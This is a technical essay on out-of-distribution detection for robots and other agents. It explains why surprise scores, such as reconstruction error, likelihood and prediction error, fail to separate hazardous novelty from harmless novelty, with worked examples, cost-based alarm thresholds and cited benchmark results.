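# Telling Hazardous Novelty from Harmless Novelty in Out-of-Distribution Detection for Agents

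## How agents detect unfamiliar situations

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning system receives input unlike the data it learned from. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which label one picture at a time. The task is harder for agents, which are systems such as robots, drones and vehicles that repeatedly observe their surroundings and act on them. An agent's mistake can injure someone, and each of its actions changes what it observes next.

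Suppose a delivery robot learned to carry parcels through the corridors of an office building on bright, dry days. One evening there, the lights are dimmer, a glass door closes off a corridor that used to be open, and the lobby floor is wet. The dim light changes nearly every pixel of the camera image, but walls and people are in familiar places, so the robot can usually carry on. The glass door changes few pixels, but the robot may drive into it. The wet floor appears in the image as little more than a sheen, but it lengthens the robot's braking distance.

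Changes in weather or lighting can be hazardous for delivery robots. In March 2026, two robots broke through the glass of bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), the engineer Vijay Kumar points out that winter dirt makes shelter glass easier for a robot to detect and that a rainstorm can make it transparent again. In Tallinn in October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing on a red light. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that standing passengers fell when a bus driver braked sharply to avoid it. The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian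 crossing*.

### Policies, world models and the training distribution

A policy is the learned rule that turns an agent's observations into actions. The delivery robot's policy takes in camera images and wheel speeds and outputs steering and braking commands. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes two common designs. The paper's example delivery drone has separate modules for perceiving, predicting, planning and controlling the propellers, while its example household robot arm has a single network that maps images directly to movements.

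Many agents also have a world model, which is trained to predict what the agent will observe next from what it has seen and done. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes planning components that use world models to predict possible futures and choose the best course of action. In the dry lobby, such a model might correctly predict that braking at a given speed stops the robot within half a metre, but the same prediction is wrong on the wet floor.

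The training distribution is the range of situations that the training conditions could have produced, with the probability of each. The training data are a finite sample from it. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't. People also call a single observation OOD when it would have been very unlikely in training. Sinha and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on a precise definition of OOD, and that engineers often blame "OOD data" for any failure to generalise.

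The boundary is blurred for other reasons too. A model can fail on a rare input even when nothing about the world has changed, because its training data contained few examples like it. Engineers usually train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but any one trip has one kind of weather, so even an ordinary trip differs from the training mix. An agent can also leave the training distribution through its own behavior, as when a drone trained on data from slow, cautious flights starts to fly aggressively. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats OOD situations as inevitable for any robot policy that works where people cannot fully control the conditions.

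### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Researchers sort these differences into two main kinds. Let X stand for the input and Y for its correct label, and write P for probabilities in training and P′ for probabilities in deployment. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look that leaves their labels alone:

P′(X) ≠ P(X), while P′(Y | X) = P(Y | X).

The second half says that any given input still has the label it would have had before. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a classifier that learned from pictures of dogs on grass and now receives a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. It is still a dog. Semantic shift is a change in what is present or what it means, which they write as

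P′(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X),

whether or not P(X) changes too. Here their example is a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and meets a fox.

Papers disagree about the second formula. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, require P(X) to stay fixed. *COOkeD* (2025) and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) instead define semantic shift as a change in P(Y), the mix of labels, as happens when new classes appear. The strict version is hard to satisfy with a new kind of object, because a picture of a glass door is a new input to a robot that has never seen one. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that a change in P(Y) naturally brings a change in P(X). A detector that measures only how unusual the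 inputs are therefore tends to respond to both kinds of shift.

*COOkeD* follows a convention in work on image classifiers and counts inputs with only a covariate shift as in-distribution, because a good classifier ought to recognise a familiar object in unfamiliar light. That is a reasonable target for classifiers but a risky assumption about a robot. If Starship's explanation is right, the Tallinn crossing signal was a familiar object in confusing light.

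Policies that learn by trial and error pose a further difficulty because their data contain no labels Y. Nasvytis and colleagues replace the label with the environment's dynamics, P(next state | state, action), which is the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. A sensory change affects what the agent observes but not the dynamics. A change in the dynamics is the counterpart of semantic shift. Hodge and colleagues illustrate a sensory change with an agent that moves from daytime to night-time operation, and a change in dynamics with an agent whose tyres have a new coefficient of friction. In this scheme, the dim corridor is a sensory change and the wet floor is a change in dynamics. The glass door counts as semantic under either definition, because it is a new kind of object and because driving forward there no longer moves the robot forward.

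### From observation to alarm

A runtime monitor watches an agent while it works and can raise an alarm. An OOD detector is a monitor that computes a surprise score for each observation, which rises as observations become less familiar. Distances between raw images are hard to model, so a neural network often condenses the observation into a shorter list of features before the detector scores it. If the score is above a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the agent switches to a fallback, a safe behaviour such as stopping.

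Most scores belong to one of four families. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give a formula for an example of each:

- A likelihood score uses an estimate p(x) of how probable the observation x was in training, and takes −log p(x), which grows as the probability shrinks.
- Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it as x̂, and the score ‖x − x̂‖² should be small for the kind of input on which the network practised.
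- Prediction error is the squared gap between what a world model predicted after the agent's last action and what the agent then observed.
- Distance to past data can be as simple as (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x lies from the training average μ and uses the covariance Σ to give more weight to directions in which the training data varied little.

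These scores mean little until someone sets a threshold. The usual way is to run the detector on ordinary data, sort the scores and pick a high percentile. Choosing the 99th percentile means that about 1 per cent of ordinary frames will score above the threshold. A robot that processes ten frames a second processes 36,000 in an hour, so it would raise about 360 false alarms an hour in ordinary conditions.

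To reduce false alarms, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only when its score stays above the threshold for three frames, so one noisy frame is not enough. If frames were independent, the chance that three given frames in a row would all exceed a 99th-percentile threshold would be about one in a million. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the true rate is higher. The monitor's threshold is also set on whole episodes, so that a small fixed fraction of successful episodes produce a false alarm. For a robot that makes many trips a day, fixing the false-alarm rate per episode is more useful than fixing it per frame.

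An agent's fallback needs to be designed as carefully as its novelty score. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes monitors that halt the policy so that a person can step in, and Hodge and colleagues add the option of an automatic safe mode with reduced performance. Stopping is a poor fallback halfway across a road, even though it works well in an office corridor. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues point out that if a drone responds to an alarm by landing, its designers have to make sure it does not land on a busy street with limited sensing.

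### Measuring the errors

A detector can fail by raising a false alarm in a harmless situation or by missing a hazard, which includes raising the alarm too late to help. To measure how often each failure happens, evaluators label test situations as positive if the detector should raise an alarm and negative if it should not. The true positive rate is the share of positives that trigger an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that do. Raising the alarm threshold lowers both rates, so it reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards.

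How good a detector's true and false positive rates are depends on how rare danger is. Suppose the delivery robot passes through 2,000 situations, of which 20 are dangerous, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It detects 19 of the 20 dangers but also raises 99 false alarms. Roughly five alarms in six are therefore false, which gives whoever answers them some reason to stop taking them seriously.

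Combining scores involves the same trade-off. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduces a monitor that scores a robot's observations and actions separately. Raising an alarm only when both scores exceeded their thresholds reduced false alarms on unfamiliar but successful episodes, and the monitor still predicted 91 per cent of failures. Letting either score trigger the alarm catches more failures, and catches them sooner. The paper suggests this option for settings where a failure could hurt people.

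Researchers often report a single figure that covers all thresholds, because each threshold gives a different pair of rates. One such figure, AUROC, is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

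AUROC doesn't measure how quickly a detector raises an alarm. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of injected fault. A prediction-error detector had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but its alarm came on average 272 steps after the fault began, in episodes with only 334 steps left to run. Its threshold was the highest score it gave to held-out ordinary data, and many faulty steps scored higher than their ordinary counterparts without reaching that threshold. A detector based on statistics of the recent past had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.839 and an average delay of 49 steps. Lowering the prediction-error detector's threshold enough to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps would make it flag, on average, 38 per cent of ordinary ones.

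In this benchmark, every step after a fault begins counts as positive, whether or not the fault put the lander at risk. The figures therefore measure how well a detector recognises change, and ignoring a harmless fault lowers a detector's score.

### Unreliable components and unreliable systems

A correct alarm about one component doesn't establish whether the agent is in danger. In Sinha and colleagues' delivery drone example, the object detector may miss a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed or a nearby tree. Both errors count equally against the detector's accuracy, but missing the tree is much more likely to cause a collision. The researchers argue that engineers should judge the competence of the whole system by asking how an error in one component affects the robot's decisions and its task.

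That judgement depends partly on timing and speed. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres a second and takes ten frames a second travels 15 centimetres between frames, so one missed detection matters little, but over ten in a row it travels a metre and a half. For a fast drone, a single missed frame can make avoidance impossible. Sinha and colleagues leave open how many consecutive misses cause a failure and how a monitor could predict this.

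Other components can also sometimes make up for an error. Serve Robotics, whose robot was in the first of the Chicago crashes, relies on three sensors and several cameras, and its chief executive told reporters that when one fails the others usually catch it. In that crash, all three sensor systems failed to detect the glass wall, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026). Coco Robotics, which ran the robot in the second crash, said no sensor had malfunctioned. Muted light made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator chose to steer through the shelter. A monitor that checked only for broken sensors would not have flagged the problem.

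A surprise score is an even weaker indicator of the state of the whole system, because it measures only how unfamiliar the input is, not whether the agent can safely continue. In the office building, a detector that compares camera images could easily give the dim corridor a higher score than the wet floor, although the wet floor is more likely to cause an accident.

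## What makes a novelty hazardous

Researchers have to measure unfamiliarity and danger separately to find out how they are related. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) proposes one set of functions to measure how much a situation differs from past experience, and another to measure how badly an agent acts in it. The framework came out of a research programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2019. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult and Scheirer, 2024) collects later applications to images, handwriting, text and the game of Monopoly.

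### Novelty and regret

The framework distinguishes the state of the world, w, from the agent's observation of it, x. The world state includes facts that no sensor picks up, such as the friction of a floor. A record E holds every world state the agent has been through, whether or not the agent remembers it. A dissimilarity function D gives a number for how much two states differ for the purposes of the task. With these pieces, the researchers define three basic kinds of novelty:

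- A world novelty is a state that differs enough from every state in the record. In symbols, min D_w(w′, w) > δ_w, where w′ runs over E and δ_w is a threshold.
- An observation novelty meets the same condition for what the agent's sensors deliver: min D_o(w′, w) > δ_o.
- An agent novelty is an observation that the agent cannot match to any of its internal states, or that it assigns to a state reserved for novel things.

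Agent novelty had no dissimilarity function at first. In *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) added one with its own threshold, δ_a, and a method for estimating it from data. They noted that the original paper gave no guidance on setting thresholds.

The wet floor in the delivery robot's lobby is a world novelty as soon as the water is there. It becomes an observation novelty if the sheen looks different enough, or once the wheels slip and the speed readings change. It becomes an agent novelty only when the robot's software registers something new.

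Regret measures how much worse an agent's action turns out than the best action available:

R(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a*),

where ℓ is the loss, a is the agent's action and a* is the best one. Dissimilarity appears nowhere in this formula, so regret can be zero in a very strange place and large in a familiar one. World regret depends on the true state of the world, and only someone with access to the truth can calculate it. Observation regret depends on what the sensors delivered, and compares the agent with the best agent that had the same data. Boult and colleagues point out that nobody can know the risk of an unknown state beforehand, so people can assign regret only after the agent has acted. Regret is therefore a way to grade novelties in an experiment, and a robot that has to decide whether to stop needs a forecast instead.

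### Managed, imperceptible, ignored and nuisance novelty

Combining the kinds of novelty with regret gives more types, some of which overlap. A managed novelty is a world novelty that causes almost no regret, such as the dim corridor if the robot steers through it normally. An imperceptible novelty is a change in the world that produces no observation novelty. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a change in the microscopic make-up of a page, which a camera cannot capture. An ignored novelty is new in the world or in the observation, but the agent does not register it as new. This need not do any harm, because an agent that never registers anything as new can still perform well.

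A nuisance novelty is one for which world regret and observation regret disagree significantly. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "nuisance". *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) also uses the term for anything new that has no bearing on the task. In its example, a video shows someone dancing in a shirt whose colour is new to the activity-recognition software, and the right answer is still "dancing".

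The formal definition of nuisance novelty can include serious dangers. Suppose a new glass door is so clean that none of the robot's sensors detects it. Based on the sensor data, driving on is the best choice, so observation regret is close to zero. World regret is large because the robot hits the door. The door is therefore both a nuisance novelty and an imperceptible one, and no monitor that relies on those sensors could give a warning in time.

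Novelty can also be useful. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, built an agent for a game similar to Minecraft and expect it to work out whether each new thing is beneficial, detrimental or irrelevant to its task. A new axe might let the agent break materials it could not break before, while an unexpected fence might cut it off from its goal.

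### Wrong predictions without worse performance

Boult and colleagues tried out their definitions on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent balances a pole on a cart. Every fiftieth of a second, the agent pushes the cart left or right. It fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not gravity, the pole's length, the strength of its own push or any sideways force on the cart.

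Their agent plans one step ahead. It simulates a push in each direction using the physics of the ordinary world, then picks the push that should leave the pole closer to upright. The researchers changed the hidden values but not the agent's simulation. They measured dissimilarity as the average squared gap between the next states under the old and new physics, which is a form of prediction error. It grew as the push's strength moved away from the value the agent assumed, and it also grew with a sideways force.

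The agent balanced the pole as well as before over a wide range of values for gravity, pole length and push strength, even though its simulations were wrong. It failed only near the physical limits, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it threw the pole out of range at once. With a sideways force, performance dropped further as the force increased.

Whether a novelty is hazardous depends on the choice the agent has to make. Stronger gravity tips the pole faster, but towards the side it already leans to, so the same push still corrects it. A sideways force acts in one direction whichever way the pole leans, so it can change which push is right. The agent only has to predict well enough to pick the better of two actions. A controller that had to choose the exact strength of each push might cope less well with the wrong value for gravity.

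CartPole also shows that regret can be zero when failure is certain. The agent's push has a strength of 10, so if the sideways force is greater than that, the pole will fall whatever the agent does, and the best action loses as much as any other. For a robot, it makes more sense to ask what happens if it carries on. A novelty is hazardous if carrying on as before in the unfamiliar condition would raise the expected harm or cost above an acceptable level, and harmless otherwise.

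The 2022 follow-up moved the exercise into three dimensions and added balls that fly around the cart. In some trials the balls changed, for example in number or size. In others their behaviour changed, and they could attack the cart. The detector caught both kinds of change in every trial, so detection alone did not show which was dangerous. Performance stayed within its normal range in 93 per cent of trials with altered balls, but in only 46 per cent of trials with altered behaviour. Detection speed did not distinguish the two either. At the hardest setting, both took about four episodes to detect, but performance stayed normal in 88 per cent of trials with altered balls and 17 per cent of trials with altered behaviour.

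### The type of shift does not settle the danger

It is tempting to treat covariate shift as the harmless kind of novelty and semantic shift as the hazardous kind. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, notes that most detection research looks for semantic shift. But whether a change affects appearance or meaning is one question, and whether the agent can safely continue is another. All four combinations occur:

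| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Dim light in a corridor that the robot can still navigate | Glare that blinds a brittle policy, so that it no longer detects a person ahead |
| Semantic shift | A new kind of sculpture, well away from the robot's route | A new glass door across the robot's route |

*HABIT* (2026) tested robot-arm policies that work alongside people and found that new clothing and body shapes reduced success only modestly. Blur also changes appearance, yet in *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) the strongest blur cut a household robot policy's success rate from 74 per cent to zero. *HABIT* also tested other unfamiliar conditions, with 20 trials of each. Both collisions in these tests happened when two people moved at the same time, a situation absent from the training data, which had only ever paired the robot with one person.

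The two people were familiar kinds of object in an unfamiliar interaction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) counts atypical interactions as semantic shift, along with new kinds of object. Semantic shift can also be harmless. In the handwriting study, a text in a new language but familiar letters is a managed novelty, because it barely affects how well the software transcribes the characters. For agents that learn by trial and error, the counterpart of semantic shift is a change in dynamics. Altered gravity and a sideways force both changed the dynamics in CartPole, but only the sideways force did much damage.

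A detector that recognised every semantic shift and ignored every covariate shift would therefore stop the robot for the sculpture and let it drive on into the glare. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that risks also differ within one type of shift, so finer categories don't remove the problem. Car makers already treat familiarity and danger separately. The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* has four scenario areas, which Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains are based on whether a situation is known or unknown and whether it is safe or unsafe.

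### Situation, policy and cost

The glare in the table is hazardous only to some robots. A robot that also measures distances with a laser might pass through it without trouble. *HABIT* tentatively attributes its policies' success with new clothes to training data that already included several people in varied colours. A policy trained only on one person in a white coat might have done worse with the same shirts.

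Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give this dependence a formal definition. The scope of a model f is the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. An ideal monitor rejects everything outside this set. A different network usually has a different scope even if it learned from the same data, so it needs a different monitor. The training distribution, by contrast, stays the same whichever network an engineer trains on it.

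The researchers illustrate the difference with a classifier of small photographs that labels 94 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Making the images two, three and four times as bright lowers its accuracy to 80, 55 and 38 per cent. No particular brightness marks where the images stop being in-distribution. At double brightness, a monitor that rejected every image would discard four correct answers for each error it prevented.

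Dario and colleagues add a third boundary, the conditions under which engineers intend a system to work. They studied software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. About 64 per cent of the 12,212 training images showed the aircraft within the intended range of positions and angles, so an image could resemble the training data and still lie outside the intended conditions. They also stress that an input that could cause an error often doesn't, because the model may be robust to it.

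Model scope covers correctness, but danger also depends on how much harm an error does. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reward as something that can shift separately from the starting position, the dynamics, the observations and the policy. In its example, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles, and the penalty for hitting one falls from 10 to 1, though the grid looks the same and the agent may move in the same way. Similarly, a bump that is trivial when the delivery robot carries paper towels could scald someone when it carries soup.

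Whether a novelty is hazardous therefore depends on the situation, the robot's policy and the harm that could result, so an image alone isn't enough to identify a hazard. The robot's designers also have to decide whose harm to count, which is partly a question of values.

### When to raise an alarm

Once the costs are fixed, a simple rule says when an alarm is worthwhile. Let p be the probability, given everything the monitor knows, that carrying on would be hazardous. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed hazard, and assume for now that a correct alarm prevents all of the harm. If the monitor raises an alarm, it pays C_false whenever there was no hazard, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper option when

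(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 1,000. The robot should then stop if the probability of a collision when it drives on is above 1/1,001, or just under 0.001. If that probability is 0.2 per cent, stopping has an expected loss of about 1 and driving on has an expected loss of 2, so the robot should stop even though it is 99.8 per cent likely that nothing is wrong. If the worst outcome were a scratched bumper with a loss of 10, the threshold would rise to 1/11, or about 0.09.

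Under this rule, a detector can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. The detector in the earlier example catches 19 of 20 dangers among 2,000 situations but raises 99 false alarms. With these values, the false alarms add a loss of 99 and the one missed danger adds 1,000, for a total of 1,099. The total would be 20,000 with no detector and 1,980 with stopping every time. These totals hold only while people keep responding to the alarms.

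The threshold also depends on the fallback. Stopping halfway across a road might cost 50 rather than 1, which raises the threshold to 50/1,050, or about 0.05. A fallback may also fail to prevent all of the harm. If C_hit is the cost that remains after a correct alarm, the threshold becomes

C_false / (C_false + C_miss − C_hit).

If stopping on the wet floor only halves the damage, C_hit is 500 and the threshold doubles to about 0.002. If stopping makes no difference, the threshold is 1 and an alarm is never worth raising. For example, when an overwhelming sideways force acts on CartPole, failure is certain, but an alarm that led only to a different push would not help.

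### Why a surprise score is not a probability of harm

The rule needs p, but most detectors supply a surprise score instead. A reconstruction error of 0.3 is not a probability, so it makes no sense to compare it with 0.001. Engineers can convert scores into probabilities, but they have to be probabilities of the right event. The detector in the three-dimensional CartPole study converts its scores into a probability that the world has changed. Its designers recorded 3,000 ordinary trials and fitted a curve to the most extreme values of each measurement, which lets the detector estimate how unusual a new value is.

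The probability of hazard has more parts:

P(hazard | x) = P(novel | x) × P(hazard | novel, x) + P(familiar | x) × P(hazard | familiar, x).

A surprise score can at best give the probability that an input is novel, P(novel | x). In the CartPole study, the detector correctly identified both the altered balls and the altered behaviour as new. If abnormal performance counts as the hazard, its frequency was 7 per cent for the altered balls and 54 per cent for the altered behaviour. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is warranted when the probability of hazard exceeds 0.2. That means an alarm for the altered behaviour but not for the altered balls, although the probability of novelty was close to 1 for both.

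The last term of the equation also matters, because agents fail in familiar conditions too. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They counted how many classification errors it would catch across two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. The easiest sets for the detector showed objects from classes the network had never learned, so every answer was wrong. Even on these sets, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of all errors in most tests, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. On images with altered brightness, blur or coarser pixels, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

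An engineer could instead record how often harm follows each level of the score and use that frequency as p. This works only if situations with the same score carry a similar risk. Suppose dim corridors and wet floors get the same score, but dim corridors are safe and a robot that keeps driving on a wet floor crashes 2 per cent of the time. If the two are equally common in the records, the estimate is 0.01 for both, and the robot stops needlessly in every dim corridor. If only one in 50 of these situations is a wet floor, the estimate for both is 0.0004, which is below the threshold of 0.001, so the robot drives across the wet floor at 20 times the acceptable risk. The records also go out of date whenever someone retrains the policy or fits new tyres, even if the score for a given image stays the same.

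Low risk thresholds are hard to check by counting accidents. To be 95 per cent confident that a condition carries a risk below 0.001, an engineer would need about 3,000 independent trials in that condition without an accident. This method doesn't work for a condition the robot has never encountered, because it has no trials there.

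## Why surprise scores mix harmless and dangerous changes

Each type of surprise score mixes harmless and dangerous changes for a different reason. Pixel errors grow with the area that changes, likelihoods depend on texture and units of measurement, prediction errors rise with randomness, and classifier scores depend on which differences the classifier needed to learn. Researchers have proposed fixes for all of these problems, but a fix often replaces one error with another.

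### Reconstruction error

For an image, an autoencoder's reconstruction error is

‖x − x̂‖² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where i runs over the pixels. Every pixel has the same weight, whatever it shows. Suppose the delivery robot's camera produces grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and the autoencoder always rebuilds the corridor as it normally looks. If new lamps make every pixel 0.1 brighter, the error is 4,096 × 0.1², or about 41. If the lighting is normal but an unfamiliar obstacle covers 4 by 4 pixels, each differing by 0.8 from the floor behind it, the error is 16 × 0.8², or about 10. The harmless lighting scores four times as high as the obstacle, so a threshold of 20 produces both a false alarm and a missed hazard.

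Moving the threshold doesn't help. At 5, the detector would catch the obstacle but would also raise an alarm whenever the brightness changed by more than about 0.035. A uniform change of 0.05 gives the same error as the obstacle, 10.24, so no threshold can separate the two. The obstacle's score rises as the robot approaches, because halving the distance doubles the obstacle's width and height in the image. It then covers 8 by 8 pixels and its error reaches 41, but the robot has only half as much room to stop. Summing absolute instead of squared differences makes the imbalance worse, with the lighting scoring about 410 and the obstacle about 13.

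A real autoencoder is less predictable. If it was trained on many levels of brightness, it may reconstruct the brighter corridor well and give it a low score. It may also reconstruct the obstacle well, leaving little error to detect.

*Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues, 2022) tested reconstruction error on more than 200,000 robot images from simulated drone flights through water tunnels, real drone flights in a factory, and a small wheeled robot in the underground corridors of a university building. The autoencoders learned only from normal images. Since nobody can list unexpected hazards in advance, the researchers treat anything novel as a potential hazard, and compare this to neophobia, the tendency of animals to avoid unfamiliar things. *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots* (2022) makes the same assumption, although it distinguishes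 low-level sensory anomalies from high-level semantic ones.

Turning back at any anomaly makes good economic sense in their main example, a drone that inspects kilometres of tunnel without radio contact. A crash loses the drone and any record of what caused it, while turning back only wastes a trip, so false alarms are acceptable. After the flight, the operators can judge whether the anomaly is hazardous and, if it is harmless, instruct the drone to ignore it in future.

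However, the score also has to rise when there is a real hazard, and it often didn't. The researchers compared a detector that shrank the whole image to 64 by 64 pixels with one that averaged the errors of small patches at full resolution. These are some of their AUROCs for telling each anomaly from normal images:

| Anomaly | Whole image | Small patches |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted camera or dirty lens | 1.00 | 0.90 |
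| Mist | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Wet tunnel ceiling | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Unfamiliar floor mats | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Person | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Water puddle | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Screws on the floor | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Tape stretched between walls | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Hanging cable | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The whole-image detector was no better than chance at detecting tape, screws and hanging cables. It was better at detecting floor mats than at detecting people, although many robots can drive over a mat. Using patches improved the results for puddles and cables but made them much worse for mist. Mist lowers the contrast of each patch, which makes the patch easy to reconstruct, so misty images usually scored as more normal than clear ones.

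The detectors also rescaled each image to the same average and spread. That would cancel the uniform brightening in the corridor example, but not a shadow or a patch of sunlight. Even with rescaling, identical images get identical scores whichever robot takes them, though the danger can depend on the robot. Mantegazza and colleagues point out that screws on the floor can puncture inflated tyres but don't matter to a drone or a robot with legs. Their test images are labelled only as normal or anomalous, with no separate label for harmless novelty, so the AUROCs don't show how often such novelty would cause a false alarm.

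### Likelihood

The likelihood score, −log p(x), can rate unfamiliar images as less surprising than the kind a model was trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) reports that image models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The researchers concluded that the models seemed to capture low-level statistics instead of meaning. They also showed that, for one simplified type of model, the problem would persist whatever parameter values training produced.

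A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, and in training each pixel varied independently around mid-grey, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Apart from a constant,

−log p(x) = ½ Σᵢ xᵢ².

An ordinary image scores about 500, give or take 22. A completely grey image scores 0, the lowest score possible, although the training process would practically never produce one. If the robot used this model, a plain grey door filling its view would score as extremely familiar even if the robot were about to hit it.

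Typicality tests address this by raising an alarm when a score is unusually low as well as when it is unusually high. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, compared likelihood with typicality on clean photographs and on photographs degraded in 15 ways, at five levels of severity. They measured typicality by how steeply the log-likelihood changes when the pixels change slightly. Likelihood was extremely sensitive to noise but was high for blurred and recoloured images. Typicality failed on noise but did much better on blur and colour.

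With an image model called Glow, likelihood had an average AUROC of only 0.36, so degraded images tended to score as more familiar than clean ones. Typicality reached 0.51. Viviers and colleagues then combined the log-likelihood L and the typicality measure T into one score,

|L − μ_L| / σ_L + |T − μ_T| / σ_T,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each measure on training data. This raised the AUROC to 0.65, and a model designed for the purpose reached 0.72.

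Those improvements suit the researchers' aim of finding faults in imaging equipment, but a robot needs to respond to some degradations more than others. Blur can make a robot fail, as it did in *RoboCasa-Shift*, yet plain likelihood makes a blurred image seem familiar. Plain likelihood also causes needless alarms about noise if the robot's policy copes well with grainy images. The combined score detects blur but still causes those needless alarms, because it is designed to respond to every departure from the training data.

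Le Lan and Dinh have argued that even a perfect density model doesn't settle which inputs are anomalous. A density is a probability per unit of whatever the sensor measures, so it changes if someone relabels the measurements. Suppose the light in the robot's building is equally likely to have any intensity x between 0 and 1. The density p(x) is then 1 everywhere, and no level of light is more surprising than another. Now suppose the camera's software stores y = √x, as many image formats roughly do. The density of the stored value is

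p(y) = p(x) × dx/dy = 2y.

A dim corridor with x = 0.01 has y = 0.1 and a density of 0.2. A bright one with x = 0.81 has y = 0.9 and a density of 1.8. By this measure, the dim corridor is now nine times less likely than the bright one, even though the building hasn't changed, the software has lost no information, and both densities are exactly right.

A likelihood ratio avoids this dependence on units. It compares how probable the input is under some alternative distribution with how probable it was in training:

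p(x | OOD) / p(x | training).

Relabelling multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that by Bayes' rule this ratio determines how likely x is to be OOD, up to a constant, whereas p(x) alone does not. In their example, the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. Using the correct training density as a detector gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Using a badly wrong density, centred far to the left, gives about 0.92, because it assigns lower density to larger values and the OOD data tend to be larger. The paper reports a similar result with image features, where making the density model fit the training data less well steadily improved its detection of OOD images.

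The ratio's weakness is that someone has to supply p(x | OOD). In the bell-curve example, the ratio is e^(2x − 2), which is about 55 at x = 3 and about 0.0003 at x = −3, even though both points were equally rare in training. If the next novelty appears at −3, the ratio makes it seem safer than ordinary data.

Li and colleagues demonstrated a related limit with an image classifier. They taught it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it an extra "OOD" class with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as OOD, but not hamsters or mice. Engineers could apply the same idea to danger by using the ratio of p(x | hazard) to p(x | safe), which would track hazard directly. But they would need examples or a model of the hazards, and they have neither for unexpected hazards.

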